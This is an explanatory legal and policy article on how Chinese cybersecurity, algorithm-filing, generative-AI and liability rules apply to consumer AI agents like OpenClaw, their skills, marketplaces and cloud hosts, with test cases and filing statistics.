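# How Chinese platform regulation applies to consumer AI agents and their marketplaces

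## What are consumer agents, and who regulates them in China?

A personal agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for one user, with that user's files, accounts or devices. It can sort a mailbox, fill in a spreadsheet, book a table or pay a bill. Since early 2026 China's largest internet companies have offered such agents to the general public, often on rented cloud servers and often with add-ons written by third parties. China already regulated online services extensively, with a cybersecurity law from 2017, a personal data law from 2021, rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and rules on generative AI from 2023. The drafters mostly had other products in mind, such as news feeds, shopping apps and chatbots. Whether the rules also apply to the agent, its add-ons and the server it runs on depends on how these products work and who supplies each part.

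### How an agent works

A consumer agent carries out tasks for its user, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, gives the example of a request to plan a weekend of good theatre and cheap food in Beijing. A chatbot would offer an itinerary, while an agent would buy the tickets, reserve the tables, pay through Alipay and put the appointments in the user's calendar.

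The language model works with a second program, which engineers call a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a command line. The model returns a next step, such as opening a certain file. The harness performs the step and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that set off the Chinese boom, is a harness. According to *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026), the user has to choose a model from an AI company, while OpenClaw supplies the instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, the connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. When an agent runs "locally", usually only the harness is on the user's machine. Unless the model is there too, each cycle sends text to the model's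 provider, including passages from any file the agent has just read.

Agents need permissions to do any of this. To answer mail, an agent needs access to the mail account, and to tidy a folder, it needs the right to delete files. Broad access makes an agent more useful but also a larger target, a trade-off that Sacks puts at the centre of the Chinese debate. Some agents reach other services through connections that those services offer. Others read the screen and tap on it as the user would, as did the agent in a phone that ByteDance and ZTE released in December 2025. Users can also permit agents to make payments. WeChat Pay has a card made for agents, which has worked with OpenClaw since September 2026, according to TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026).

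A skill is an add-on, usually by a third party, that gives an agent instructions or code for a new task. In OpenClaw it is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and directions for the model. According to *Skills*, part of the project's documentation, OpenClaw starts each run by reading the descriptions of the installed skills. It then makes any passwords or access keys that the user has assigned to them available to the running program, and adds a list of the skills to the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Some skills contain only prose, while others come with an installer that downloads a program. The documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them, though a single command is enough to install one from ClawHub, the project's public skill marketplace. Because a skill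 can be content, software or both, it fits awkwardly into a legal system that regulates the two through different offices.

A common Chinese word for agents is ambiguous. Sacks lists two terms for an agent, *daili* (proxy) and *zizhu zhinengti* (roughly, autonomous intelligent entity), and everyday usage shortens the second to *zhinengti*. But *zhinengti* also refers to the chat characters that users create in apps such as ByteDance's Doubao by writing a personality, choosing a name and voice, and publishing the result for others to talk to. These characters normally can't access anyone's files. The Implementation Opinions, a policy document on agents that three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026, define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.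 OpenClaw fits that definition well, unlike role-play characters. A Chinese headline about a crackdown on *zhinengti* may therefore concern the characters rather than software that can delete all of a user's email.

### OpenClaw in China

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software in November 2025. Within a few months it had a Chinese nickname, "raising a lobster", after its logo. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday in March 2026 to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. Freelancers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install it at a customer's home, and charged again to remove it.

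The cloud companies had a commercial interest in agents, which continuously use rented computing power and paid models. Tencent Cloud built a template that set up OpenClaw on a rented server with one click. Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 customers had deployed OpenClaw on Tencent Cloud's small-server product by March, though this counts installations, not continued use. Low prices for domestic models also helped. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) cites one Chinese founder's estimate that two tasks cost about 1 yuan with a domestic model and $9 with a foreign one. Local governments offered subsidies, and a development zone in Hefei promised computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan for OpenClaw projects. The central government was more cautious, and in the same weeks it warned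 state agencies and state-owned firms against installing the software on office computers.

Products followed quickly, and they differ in ways that matter legally. Alibaba Cloud's JVS Claw is a phone app and Baidu's DuClaw runs in a web page, but both run the agent on the company's servers. Xiaomi tested miclaw on its own phones with its own model. Tencent's QClaw ran on the user's computer and accepted instructions through WeChat, the chat app that more than a billion people use. Tencent also launched WorkBuddy, a desktop agent for office work, and a Clawbot inside WeChat. The Clawbot manages email, calendar and files from a chat window, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

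The OpenClaw craze did not last. By September the United States had more running copies than China, and Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, blames the difficulty of the software and the cost of model use. Tencent stopped taking new QClaw users on 24 September, will close the service on 24 December, and is steering users to WorkBuddy, according to TechNode's *Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). The regulatory question remains because, although the do-it-yourself version has declined, the big platforms are still releasing their own agents. NetEase, a rival, had released 82 versions of its desktop agent LobsterAI by October and wrote a migration tool to attract Tencent's departing users, according to ChinaTechNews' *NetEase Capitalizes on Tencent AI Shutdown as Chinese Desktop Agent Competition Intensifies* (2026). In June Tencent began testing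 Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, with a full launch planned for the third quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*.

### The parties behind one agent

Suppose a user rents a small server, sets up OpenClaw on it with the host's template, pays MiniMax for the use of a model, and adds a skill that files invoices. The agent then deletes a month of the user's mail. Six parties were involved. The model provider's system chose the deletion, and the agent developer wrote the harness that performed it. The cloud host supplied the server and the template. The skill author wrote the instructions the model was following, and the marketplace distributed them. The user granted access to the mailbox and may never have checked the settings. A chat app may also carry the user's orders, and the mail service has its own interest in who is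 logging in.

Companies combine these roles in different ways. A Tencent Cloud source told Caixin that the cloud side prepares the environment, entry points and tools, while model companies handle the reasoning. The division is different inside WeChat. TMTPost's October 2026 article *小微灰度的第130天* says that Xiaowei runs on a model from the WeChat team, passes some hard questions to DeepSeek, and relies on the owners of mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat) to provide the coffee or the taxi. It says those owners write the skills that Xiaowei uses to call on them. TMTPost labels the article as AI-generated, so the details should be treated with some caution, but the arrangement is natural for a company that already owns the chat app, the payment system and a cloud.

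Chinese law assigns duties to the provider of a generative AI service, the network operator, the handler of personal information and the operator of an e-commerce platform. These roles are older than "the harness developer" and "the skill author", to which the law assigns no duties as such. One party in the chain can hold several of the older roles, and another can hold none. The Implementation Opinions match the actual products more closely, listing developers, development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers, but they do not list cloud hosts separately.

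### The regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI, and it coordinates enforcement of data protection law. It shares its staff with an office of the Communist Party's central leadership, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator of its size. Companies file their algorithms and generative AI services with the CAC.

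The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecom and cloud businesses, supervises devices and phone apps, and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. In March 2026 it used that database to publish security advice on OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles consumer protection, advertising, unfair competition and monopoly cases, so it would probably take complaints that an agent's seller misled buyers or that a platform shut out a rival's agent.

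The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, investigate hacking and fraud. They also supervise a scheme under which operators grade their own networks by importance and secure them accordingly. The police are the main concern for someone who uploads a password-stealing skill, since they can bring a criminal case.

Two technical bodies are also involved, though neither can fine anyone. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, monitors threats and issues warnings. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) covered CNCERT's 10 March alert. English-language headlines often attribute such alerts to "the regulator", which makes them sound like orders rather than advice.

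These offices' responsibilities overlap. The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator jointly issued the 2022 algorithm rules, and each can enforce them within its own field. Sector regulators such as the central bank add requirements for their own industries.

### Which norms can carry a penalty

Chinese official documents are ranked by legal force, and a document's title indicates much about its rank. The Legislation Law sets out which bodies may issue which kinds of documents, and the Administrative Penalties Law sets out which kinds may create penalties.

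| Norm | Who issues it | Example | What penalty it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law | Any, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 | Any except detention |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | 2022 algorithm rules; 2023 generative AI measures | Warning, public criticism, limited fine |
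| Policy opinion | Ministries or the State Council | Implementation Opinions on agents | None |
| Standard | Standards authorities, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | National standards on AI security | None of its own |
| Industry pact | Associations and companies | Self-discipline conventions | None from the state |

The maximum fines in the first and third rows differ widely. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Where no higher law covers the conduct, the State Council generally limits fines that a ministry creates by its own rule to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the conduct has harmed health or financial safety. These amounts are trivial for a company of Tencent's size, so drafters of departmental rules refer to higher laws for heavier penalties. The 2023 generative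 AI measures do this. Where no law applies, they let the authorities issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service if a firm refuses to comply. Suspension would probably hurt an agent seller more than a fine within the State Council's limits.

The instruments in the lower rows also affect companies. Some standards are mandatory, and other laws punish companies that fail to meet them. Most TC260 documents are formally voluntary, but they carry more weight when officials use them as a checklist. For example, companies that file a generative AI service with the CAC assess it against a TC260 text. Policy opinions set priorities for ministries and local governments, and companies read them as notice of rules to come. But a company that ignores a policy opinion without breaking a law or rule has committed no offence, so an official who wants to punish it must find a basis in a higher-level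 instrument.

### Three test cases

Three recurring products are enough to try the rules on. They differ mainly in how many links of the chain one company holds.

Case A is a hosted agent (one that runs on a provider's servers) that a large platform sells through its own chat app. The platform develops and hosts the agent, runs the marketplace, and may also provide the model. Tencent's Clawbot and Xiaowei are the nearest real examples, although TMTPost reported that Xiaowei's main entry point was still in limited testing at the end of October 2026. QClaw does not quite fit because it carried out tasks on the user's own computer.

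In case B, an individual writes a skill and uploads it to a marketplace. The author has no company or server, and may be a student who wrote the skill to sort invoices. Thousands of people can install it, and their agents then follow its instructions with whatever permissions the agents already have. The marketplace may be a section of a Chinese platform's app or a foreign site such as ClawHub.

Case C is a self-run agent, meaning an open-source agent that a user installs at home. The standard example is OpenClaw on a family laptop. The code is free, its creator is abroad, and no company in China sells the agent to the user. The only Chinese business involved may be the one that bills the user for a model. In the spring of 2026, many people put OpenClaw on a rented server. Their setups fall between cases A and C because they run case C's free software on a host like case A's.

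## Must a personal agent be filed with the regulator?

A company that offers a personal agent to the Chinese public should expect two procedures. One covers its algorithms, under the 2022 algorithm rules. The other covers the generative AI service and ends in either filing with the CAC or a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves needs neither. Both procedures depend on whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase fits a private assistant badly, but officials seem to apply it much more widely than its wording suggests.

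### Algorithm filing

The 2022 rules cover internet information services in mainland China that use "algorithmic recommendation technology". The term covers more than news feeds. Article 2 lists five categories of algorithm: generative or synthetic, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The list is open-ended, but the company must use the algorithm "to provide information to users".

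An agent that drafts an email falls into the generative category, and one that finds and ranks restaurants also uses search and ranking algorithms. The dispatching and decision-making category sounds closest to what an agent does, but the drafters probably had in mind systems that assign orders to couriers, since Article 20 protects the pay and rest of workers who get their jobs through an algorithm. A seller could argue that the wording about providing information excludes an agent that only moves files between folders. This argument is weak for actual products, because nearly all of them also chat with the user and report what they have done.

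Not every service within Article 2 has to file. Article 24 requires filing only for services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate it in *Translation*. A provider that meets this public-opinion test must report through an online system "within 10 working days of providing services". It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. The city of Guangzhou's guide for companies, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment, and the text for publication.

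The national or provincial cyberspace office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry or, if the documents are incomplete, to refuse and explain why. The provider must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. It has 10 working days to report a change in the filed information and 20 to cancel the filing after it closes the service. If Tencent filed QClaw, the 20 working days will run from the closure on 24 December.

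The authorities first warn or publicly criticize a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the omission. They can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,700) only if it refuses to correct the omission or the circumstances are grave. If a provider files with false documents, they revoke the filing, and in grave cases they impose the same suspension and fine.

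Formally, filing is a notification, and Article 25 gives officials no ground to reject a complete set of documents. However, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025) describes the legal character of filing as contested and the limits of what providers must report as unclear. It proposes that the law treat filing as a purely factual administrative act. The dispute affects whether an unfiled agent can lawfully be on the market. It can if filing only creates a record, although its paperwork is missing, but not if filing works as a licence.

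### Filing and registration of generative AI services

Article 17 of the CAC's (国家网信办) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the generative AI measures, requires providers of generative services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Taken literally, this adds little, because the 2022 rules already covered generative algorithms, and their Articles 24 and 27 already required both steps from any provider that met the test. Two weeks after the measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, presented algorithm filing and the security assessment as the core requirements for generative products.

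Regulators have since created a separate filing for the generative service itself, with its own numbers and public list. The CAC says it does this under the 2023 measures, but the measures mention only the filing of algorithms. They contain no registration procedure at all. The working definition of registration comes from the CAC's periodic notices, which assign to local offices any application or function that directly calls a filed model "through an API or other means". (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) A company penalized for not registering could use this gap to contest the penalty, though few companies that need the CAC's goodwill are likely to try.

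To file, a company applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the CAC. 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the Jincheng Tongda firm, explain in *企业AI备案了吗* that filing usually requires a systematic account of the model's origin and training data, the service's functions and security measures, and the company's content moderation and risk controls. A national standard sets out good practice. CSET, an American research centre, provides an English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its introduction, CSET mentions procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data, but doubts that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

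Registration is for applications built on a model that someone else has already filed. The local office mainly wants to know who operates the application, which model it calls, what it offers and how the operator will keep it safe.

Most personal agents should qualify for registration. 朱 and 吕 think that writing prompts, arranging workflows, connecting a knowledge base and fixing the output format do not normally change the status of a filed model, and a harness consists largely of such things. A company has to file instead if it trains its own model, or if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is a grey area. Regulators have published no threshold, so 朱 and 吕 suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially, and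 who controls the model and is responsible for its output. This will come up often with agents, because companies have good reason to fine-tune models to operate apps better.

Algorithm filing and generative AI filing overlap, and lawyers describe the overlap differently. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "dual filing". In its example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, the search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filing and the generative model needs generative AI filing. The rules don't separate the two so clearly, because Article 2 of the 2022 rules also lists generative algorithms, and Article 17 of the 2023 measures refers generative services to algorithm filing. Reed Smith, a law firm, advised companies in 2026 to do both for any agent product they provide to outsiders. An agent that can search the web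 would need both filings under either approach.

Practice has also moved away from the wording on timing. The 2022 rules allow 10 working days after launch for filing, but Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) treats filing and the security assessment as duties to complete before launch, and 朱 and 吕 likewise describe filing and registration as preconditions for going online. After filing, the 2022 rules require a report only when the filed information changes, so NetEase's 82 versions of LobsterAI would not require 82 reports. But a chatbot that turns into an agent probably does change its filed form of service and field of application.

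### Services that are not offered to the public

The 2023 measures apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio, video and other content to "the public within the territory" of China. The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The CAC added this exemption after consulting on a draft in April 2023. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, say it lightened the burden on model research and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

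An agent that a company gives only to its own staff therefore falls outside the measures, though data protection law still applies to the data staff enter into it. But if the company packages the agent as a product for customers or suppliers, Chinese regulators are likely to treat it as provided to the public, according to Reed Smith. Likewise, a company that builds a rented model into its own app is no longer just a user of AI, because the app's users deal with the app and may never learn whose model it runs on.

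The sensible reading of the measures is that "public" describes who may sign up, so a seller that offers personal agents to anyone runs a public service even though each agent serves one person. A free email service is public in the same way, although each mailbox has one owner. The measures set no number of users above which a service becomes public, and an official question-and-answer text on them, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, answers the question about scope by repeating Article 2.

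An agent's plans, messages and summaries are all text, so the seller's alternative argument, that an agent acts and does not generate content, fails. It fails under the 2022 rules for the same reason. Whether the duties that follow from filing make sense for an agent's actions is a separate matter.

### The public-opinion test

The official definition comes from the CAC's rules on security assessments. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, by 王 and 杨, two lawyers at the Guantao firm, quotes both parts. The first lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreams, information sharing and mini-programs, along with any service that has such a function attached. The second covers other internet information services that give the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can mobilise the public to carry out specific activities.

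An agent that sorts mail and files invoices doesn't fit either part, because only the user sees its output and nobody uses it to express opinions to others. An agent inside a chat app comes closer to fitting, because groups, public accounts and mini-programs are all on the list. But these functions belong to the chat app, which had them long before it added the agent, and it's debatable whether an agent that can access them has them "attached".

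A regulator who wants to include private assistants has a better argument under the second part of the test. A service that answers millions of people separately can still influence them all in the same direction, and an agent can also post, forward or buy on their behalf. But by this argument, any popular generative product would qualify. Article 17 applies only to generative services that meet the test, so its drafters must have assumed that some services offered to the public would not. If every service with many users meets the test, it's hard to say which services those are.

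Regulators appear to interpret the test broadly. 王 and 杨 report this from experience, and advise companies that almost any information service for the public may meet it. The Guangzhou guide's summary of algorithm filing omits the test and states that every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users in China has to file. 朱 and 吕 describe an inspection of a company that had connected its app to a filed model and thought the model's filing was enough. The local cyberspace office decided that the app was a generative service for the public and had to be filed or registered. In the lawyers' account, the office did not apply the test. They don't name the company, though, so the app may have had a comment section or another feature that would have met it.

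Filings for services that run on phones are stronger evidence that a personal agent must be filed. On 15 July 2026 the authorities published filings for seven of them, including Apple Intelligence, according to 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). Apple Intelligence is a set of functions built into Apple's devices, such as rewriting a user's own text, and has little to do with forums or mass mobilisation. If the CAC files that as a generative service under the measures, it can hardly leave out an assistant that also has access to the user's chat account. The filings aren't conclusive, since a company may file out of caution even when a court might excuse it. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, especially those with many users, and filing is a small burden by comparison.

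A pending reform could make the public-opinion test less important. In July 2026 the CAC consulted for a second time on revising the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services. Article 8 of the draft, in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require every internet information service to obtain approval from the telecom authority, whether or not it could influence opinion. Article 14 would bar internet access providers from serving anyone without an approval number. Services that meet the public-opinion test would still need a security assessment. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the law professor Wang Limei counts agents among the forms that internet information services now take. This is an academic's comment on a draft, but it is consistent with the CAC's practice.

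### Foreign models

Under Article 22 of the 2023 measures, a provider is any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface. A foreign company that sells access to its model to users in China is therefore a provider. Under Article 20, the CAC notifies "relevant bodies" of services from abroad that break the rules, and those bodies take technical and other measures against them, which in practice means blocking. The penalties in Article 21 also apply to providers, and the article does not mention people who merely use a foreign model.

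A Chinese company faces more obstacles if it builds its agent on a foreign model. Registration is open only to applications that call a filed model, so if the foreign model is unfiled, the company would have to complete the full filing itself and describe training data it has never seen. Reed Smith notes that in practice only local companies, or foreign ones with a presence in China, can file. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC reviews products more cautiously when they rely on foreign software services or servers abroad, partly because these often lack controls against prohibited content.

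App stores acted on this early. According to 解 and 赵, a leading store operator announced on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, and cited the rules on deep synthesis (synthetic media). An agent sold openly in China will therefore probably run on a Chinese model or on one that its owner has filed there. Apple's filing shows that a foreign brand is not in itself an obstacle.

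### What the published lists show

The CAC announces new filings every two months or so. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, reports 133 services filed in September and October. Three of them run on phones, and one offers anthropomorphic interaction, a type of service with additional rules of its own. Local offices registered 224 applications in the same two months. The totals have grown quickly:

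| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 朱 and 吕 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), which uses "registered" for services that were filed. English reports often confuse the two procedures, so it's worth checking which one a figure refers to.

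Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February 2026. In September and October, there were nearly three times as many filings and almost five times as many registrations. One likely reason is that applications multiply faster than the models they depend on. Official pressure probably contributed too, since in April the CAC made missing filings and registrations an early target of a national campaign. Beijing alone added 106 registered services on 19 November, bringing its total to 352, according to 界面's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

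The notice of 20 November counts phone-based and anthropomorphic services separately but has no category for agents, so its totals don't show whether any of the 2,200 entries is software that acts on its own. Local announcements can give even less detail. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026) notes that the announcement it covered gave neither the names nor the functions of the new services. Names would help only partly, because a product called a *zhinengti* may be a chat character.

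Agents built on filed models would normally be among the 955 registered applications. A company may also treat its agent as a new function of a product it has already filed, but one recent case suggests that extending a filed product can require a new filing. In November Apple Intelligence completed a filing to cover tablets and laptops as well as phones, according to a related headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If extending the same functions to other devices requires a new filing, giving a chatbot the ability to spend money should require one too, though no published rule settles this.

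### Cases A, B and C

The platform in case A offers its agent to anyone with an account, so the 2023 measures apply to it, even if it rents the model from another company. It could argue that the public-opinion test doesn't cover its agent, but it has little room to do so when the agent is part of an app with groups, public accounts and mini-programs. In practice it should file its algorithms and also file or register the service. Registration is enough if every model behind the agent is on the CAC's list. According to TMTPost, Xiaowei runs partly on Tencent's own model, so Tencent needs a filing for that model before it can register the service instead of filing it.

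Tencent probably can't wait to file until Xiaowei's limited test is over if the test includes several thousand WeChat users. The exemption covers research and development only while the company isn't serving the public, and neither set of rules makes an exception for trials. Ordinary users whom a company picks for a test are still members of the public, but a test among employees would be exempt.

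In case B, the student who uploads an invoice skill has to do neither, because the student provides a folder of instructions. The user's agent reads it, and a model that someone else supplies does the generating. Being a private person would not exempt the student, since Article 22 expressly includes individuals among providers. The 2022 rules don't apply either, because the student runs no information service.

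The answer changes if the skill sends each invoice to a model on the student's own server. The student is then offering a generative service to the public through an interface. On any literal reading, the public-opinion test should not cover an invoice reader, but officials favour a broad reading under which it might have to be registered. According to Reed Smith, only companies can file in practice, so the student could not register as an individual. The student could start a company, but rewriting the skill so that the user's own model reads the invoices is simpler and better for the user's privacy.

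The marketplace in case B has a filing duty separate from any duty to check the skills it lists, because it lets strangers share material with the public and the definition names "information sharing" as a covered service. A Chinese marketplace that also ranks or recommends skills has to file the algorithms it uses to do so, and the wording and the practice agree on this point. ClawHub operates from abroad, so the CAC can have it blocked but has little chance of making it file.

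In Case C, the user does not need to file. A family that runs OpenClaw on its own laptop offers nothing to the public, and Article 2 covers only services offered to the public. The project that publishes OpenClaw supplies a harness without a model, so it is hard to call the project the provider of a generative service. The company that sells access to the model is a provider under Article 22 and must have completed any required filing. If the family connects a foreign model instead, the foreign company is in breach, not the family, and the authorities' remedy is to block the service. The user's position changes only if they offer the agent to the public. Sharing it with their children does not count, but selling access to it in a chat group probably does.

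People who run OpenClaw on a rented server are harder to classify. If the user chooses the model, pays for it separately and holds the keys, the cloud company has only rented out a machine with some software on it, and the user is in the same position as the family with the laptop. Tencent Cloud's one-click template was close to this. DuClaw is Baidu's own hosted service and belongs with case A. Between the two are hosts that include a model in the monthly price or put their own brand on the agent. A host's claim that it only rents out computers gets weaker as it supplies more of the service under its own name.

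## Do rules written for generated content cover an agent's actions?

The rules cover the content an agent generates but few of its actions. A company that offers an agent to the public must follow the 2023 generative AI measures and the 2025 labelling measures, but nearly all the duties in them concern text, pictures, sound and video. If an agent empties the wrong folder, the company may not have breached any of these duties, and a user who wants compensation has to turn to the general law of contract and tort (wrongful harm outside a contract). In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on how that law applies to AI.

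### What a provider must do about content

Article 9 of the 2023 measures holds providers responsible for generated content as its producers. A chatbot company therefore can't claim to be merely carrying other people's speech when its model writes something illegal. Article 4 lists what a service must not generate, including incitement to subvert the state, and requires providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable.

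Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law through the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service, and keep records. Article 9 requires an agreement with registered users that sets out both sides' rights and duties. Other articles require the provider to state what the service is for, protect what users type in, keep the service "safe, stable and continuous", and run a complaints channel.

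The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued the labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label, which is a notice or symbol that a person can perceive, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which records that the content is synthetic, who provided it and a reference number. For text, the visible label can appear at the beginning, at the end, at a suitable point in between, or in the surrounding interface. Files that users download or export must also carry the visible label. A provider may supply a copy without the visible label at a user's request if the agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

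The labelling measures build on the deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the authenticity of synthetic content as the focus of those earlier rules. Labels serve the same purpose by keeping people from mistaking a generated face or article for a real one. They don't help a user whose files an agent has deleted, because that user already knows a machine was involved.

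### The duties applied to three actions

An agent that deletes a file generates no content except a message telling the user that it has finished. The provider has nothing unlawful to take down, nothing to label, and no reader to protect.

An email is closer to what the drafters had in mind. The agent writes the text, so the provider answers for it if it contains a defamatory claim, for example. But an agent can also do serious damage by sending one client's contract to another, even if the email's text is unobjectionable, and the content duties don't address the choice of recipient. The labelling measures are also hard to apply. A notice in the agent's interface satisfies the wording on text, but only the user sees it, and the user already knows that a machine wrote the message. It is unclear whether sending counts as exporting, which would require the label to travel with the text. An attached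 picture should carry both labels.

To place an order, an agent fills in a form and pays. If it buys 100 boxes of printer paper when the user asked for ten, its message ("ordered 100 boxes") is still accurate.

| Duty | Deleting a file | Sending an email | Placing an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for content as its producer | No object | Covers the text, not the recipient | Covers a note to the seller, not the purchase |
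| Stop, delete and report unlawful output | No object | Can prevent repeats, can't recall the message | No object |
| Act against users who break the law | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Agreement with the user | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Visible label | No object | Unclear | No object |
| Hidden label | No object | Fits attached files | No object |
| Safe and stable service | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

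Only the duties about the relationship with the user fit agents, and even these were drafted with a chatbot in mind. For example, the measures require an agreement with the user but don't require it to say which actions the agent may take without being asked or who pays for a wrong action.

Article 13, in the last row, gives a regulator the best basis for acting against a destructive agent under the existing text, because it requires a safe service and doesn't mention content. A company would reply that "safe", listed with "stable" and "continuous", refers to keeping the service running and secure, which is the more natural reading. The CAC could still read "safe" more broadly without amending the measures.

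### Fault as the general rule

The measures leave compensation to other laws. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article Opinion on how judges should decide disputes that involve AI. It is separate from the Implementation Opinions on agents. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the court's Opinion is a judicial policy document, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, so it creates no new law. In practice it carries considerable authority with lower courts.

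Under Article 3, a court must apply Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code unless a statute provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. Article 1165(1) makes a person liable for wrongfully harming another through fault. According to Zhao, the claimant generally has to prove the defendant's fault under this ordinary rule, while under presumed fault the defendant has to prove its absence.

Article 3 doesn't single out software or generative AI, and that distinction comes from how the court treats products. Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026), a law professor's commentary on the Opinion, explains that AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability, which makes the maker liable for defects regardless of fault. Generative AI mostly outputs information and causes no direct bodily harm, so liability in principle requires fault.

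Article 3 lists the "degree of autonomy" among the factors for judging fault, but doesn't specify whether greater autonomy counts for or against the provider. Other factors include the setting, transparency, the potential risks, the precautions that developers and providers took and could technically have taken, and the user's ability to foresee and control the harm. Sun finds a higher duty of care for providers in high-risk fields such as medicine and finance, but ties it to the risk of the use rather than to the system's autonomy. A provider could argue that a user who switched off every confirmation chose the autonomy and should bear the result. In most consumer cases the user has the better argument, because the company designed the agent to act unasked, and the less the user can foresee or control, the weaker the case for blaming the user.

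*技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), published in the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, reports that the drafting group regarded infringement by generative AI as highly similar to traditional online infringement. Members of the court's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain AI companies' profit motive and push them to take more responsibility for safety. The court has also signalled patience with the industry. According to Dang's *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (2026), the court's annual report in March included the phrase "margin for error" in reference to technological innovation.

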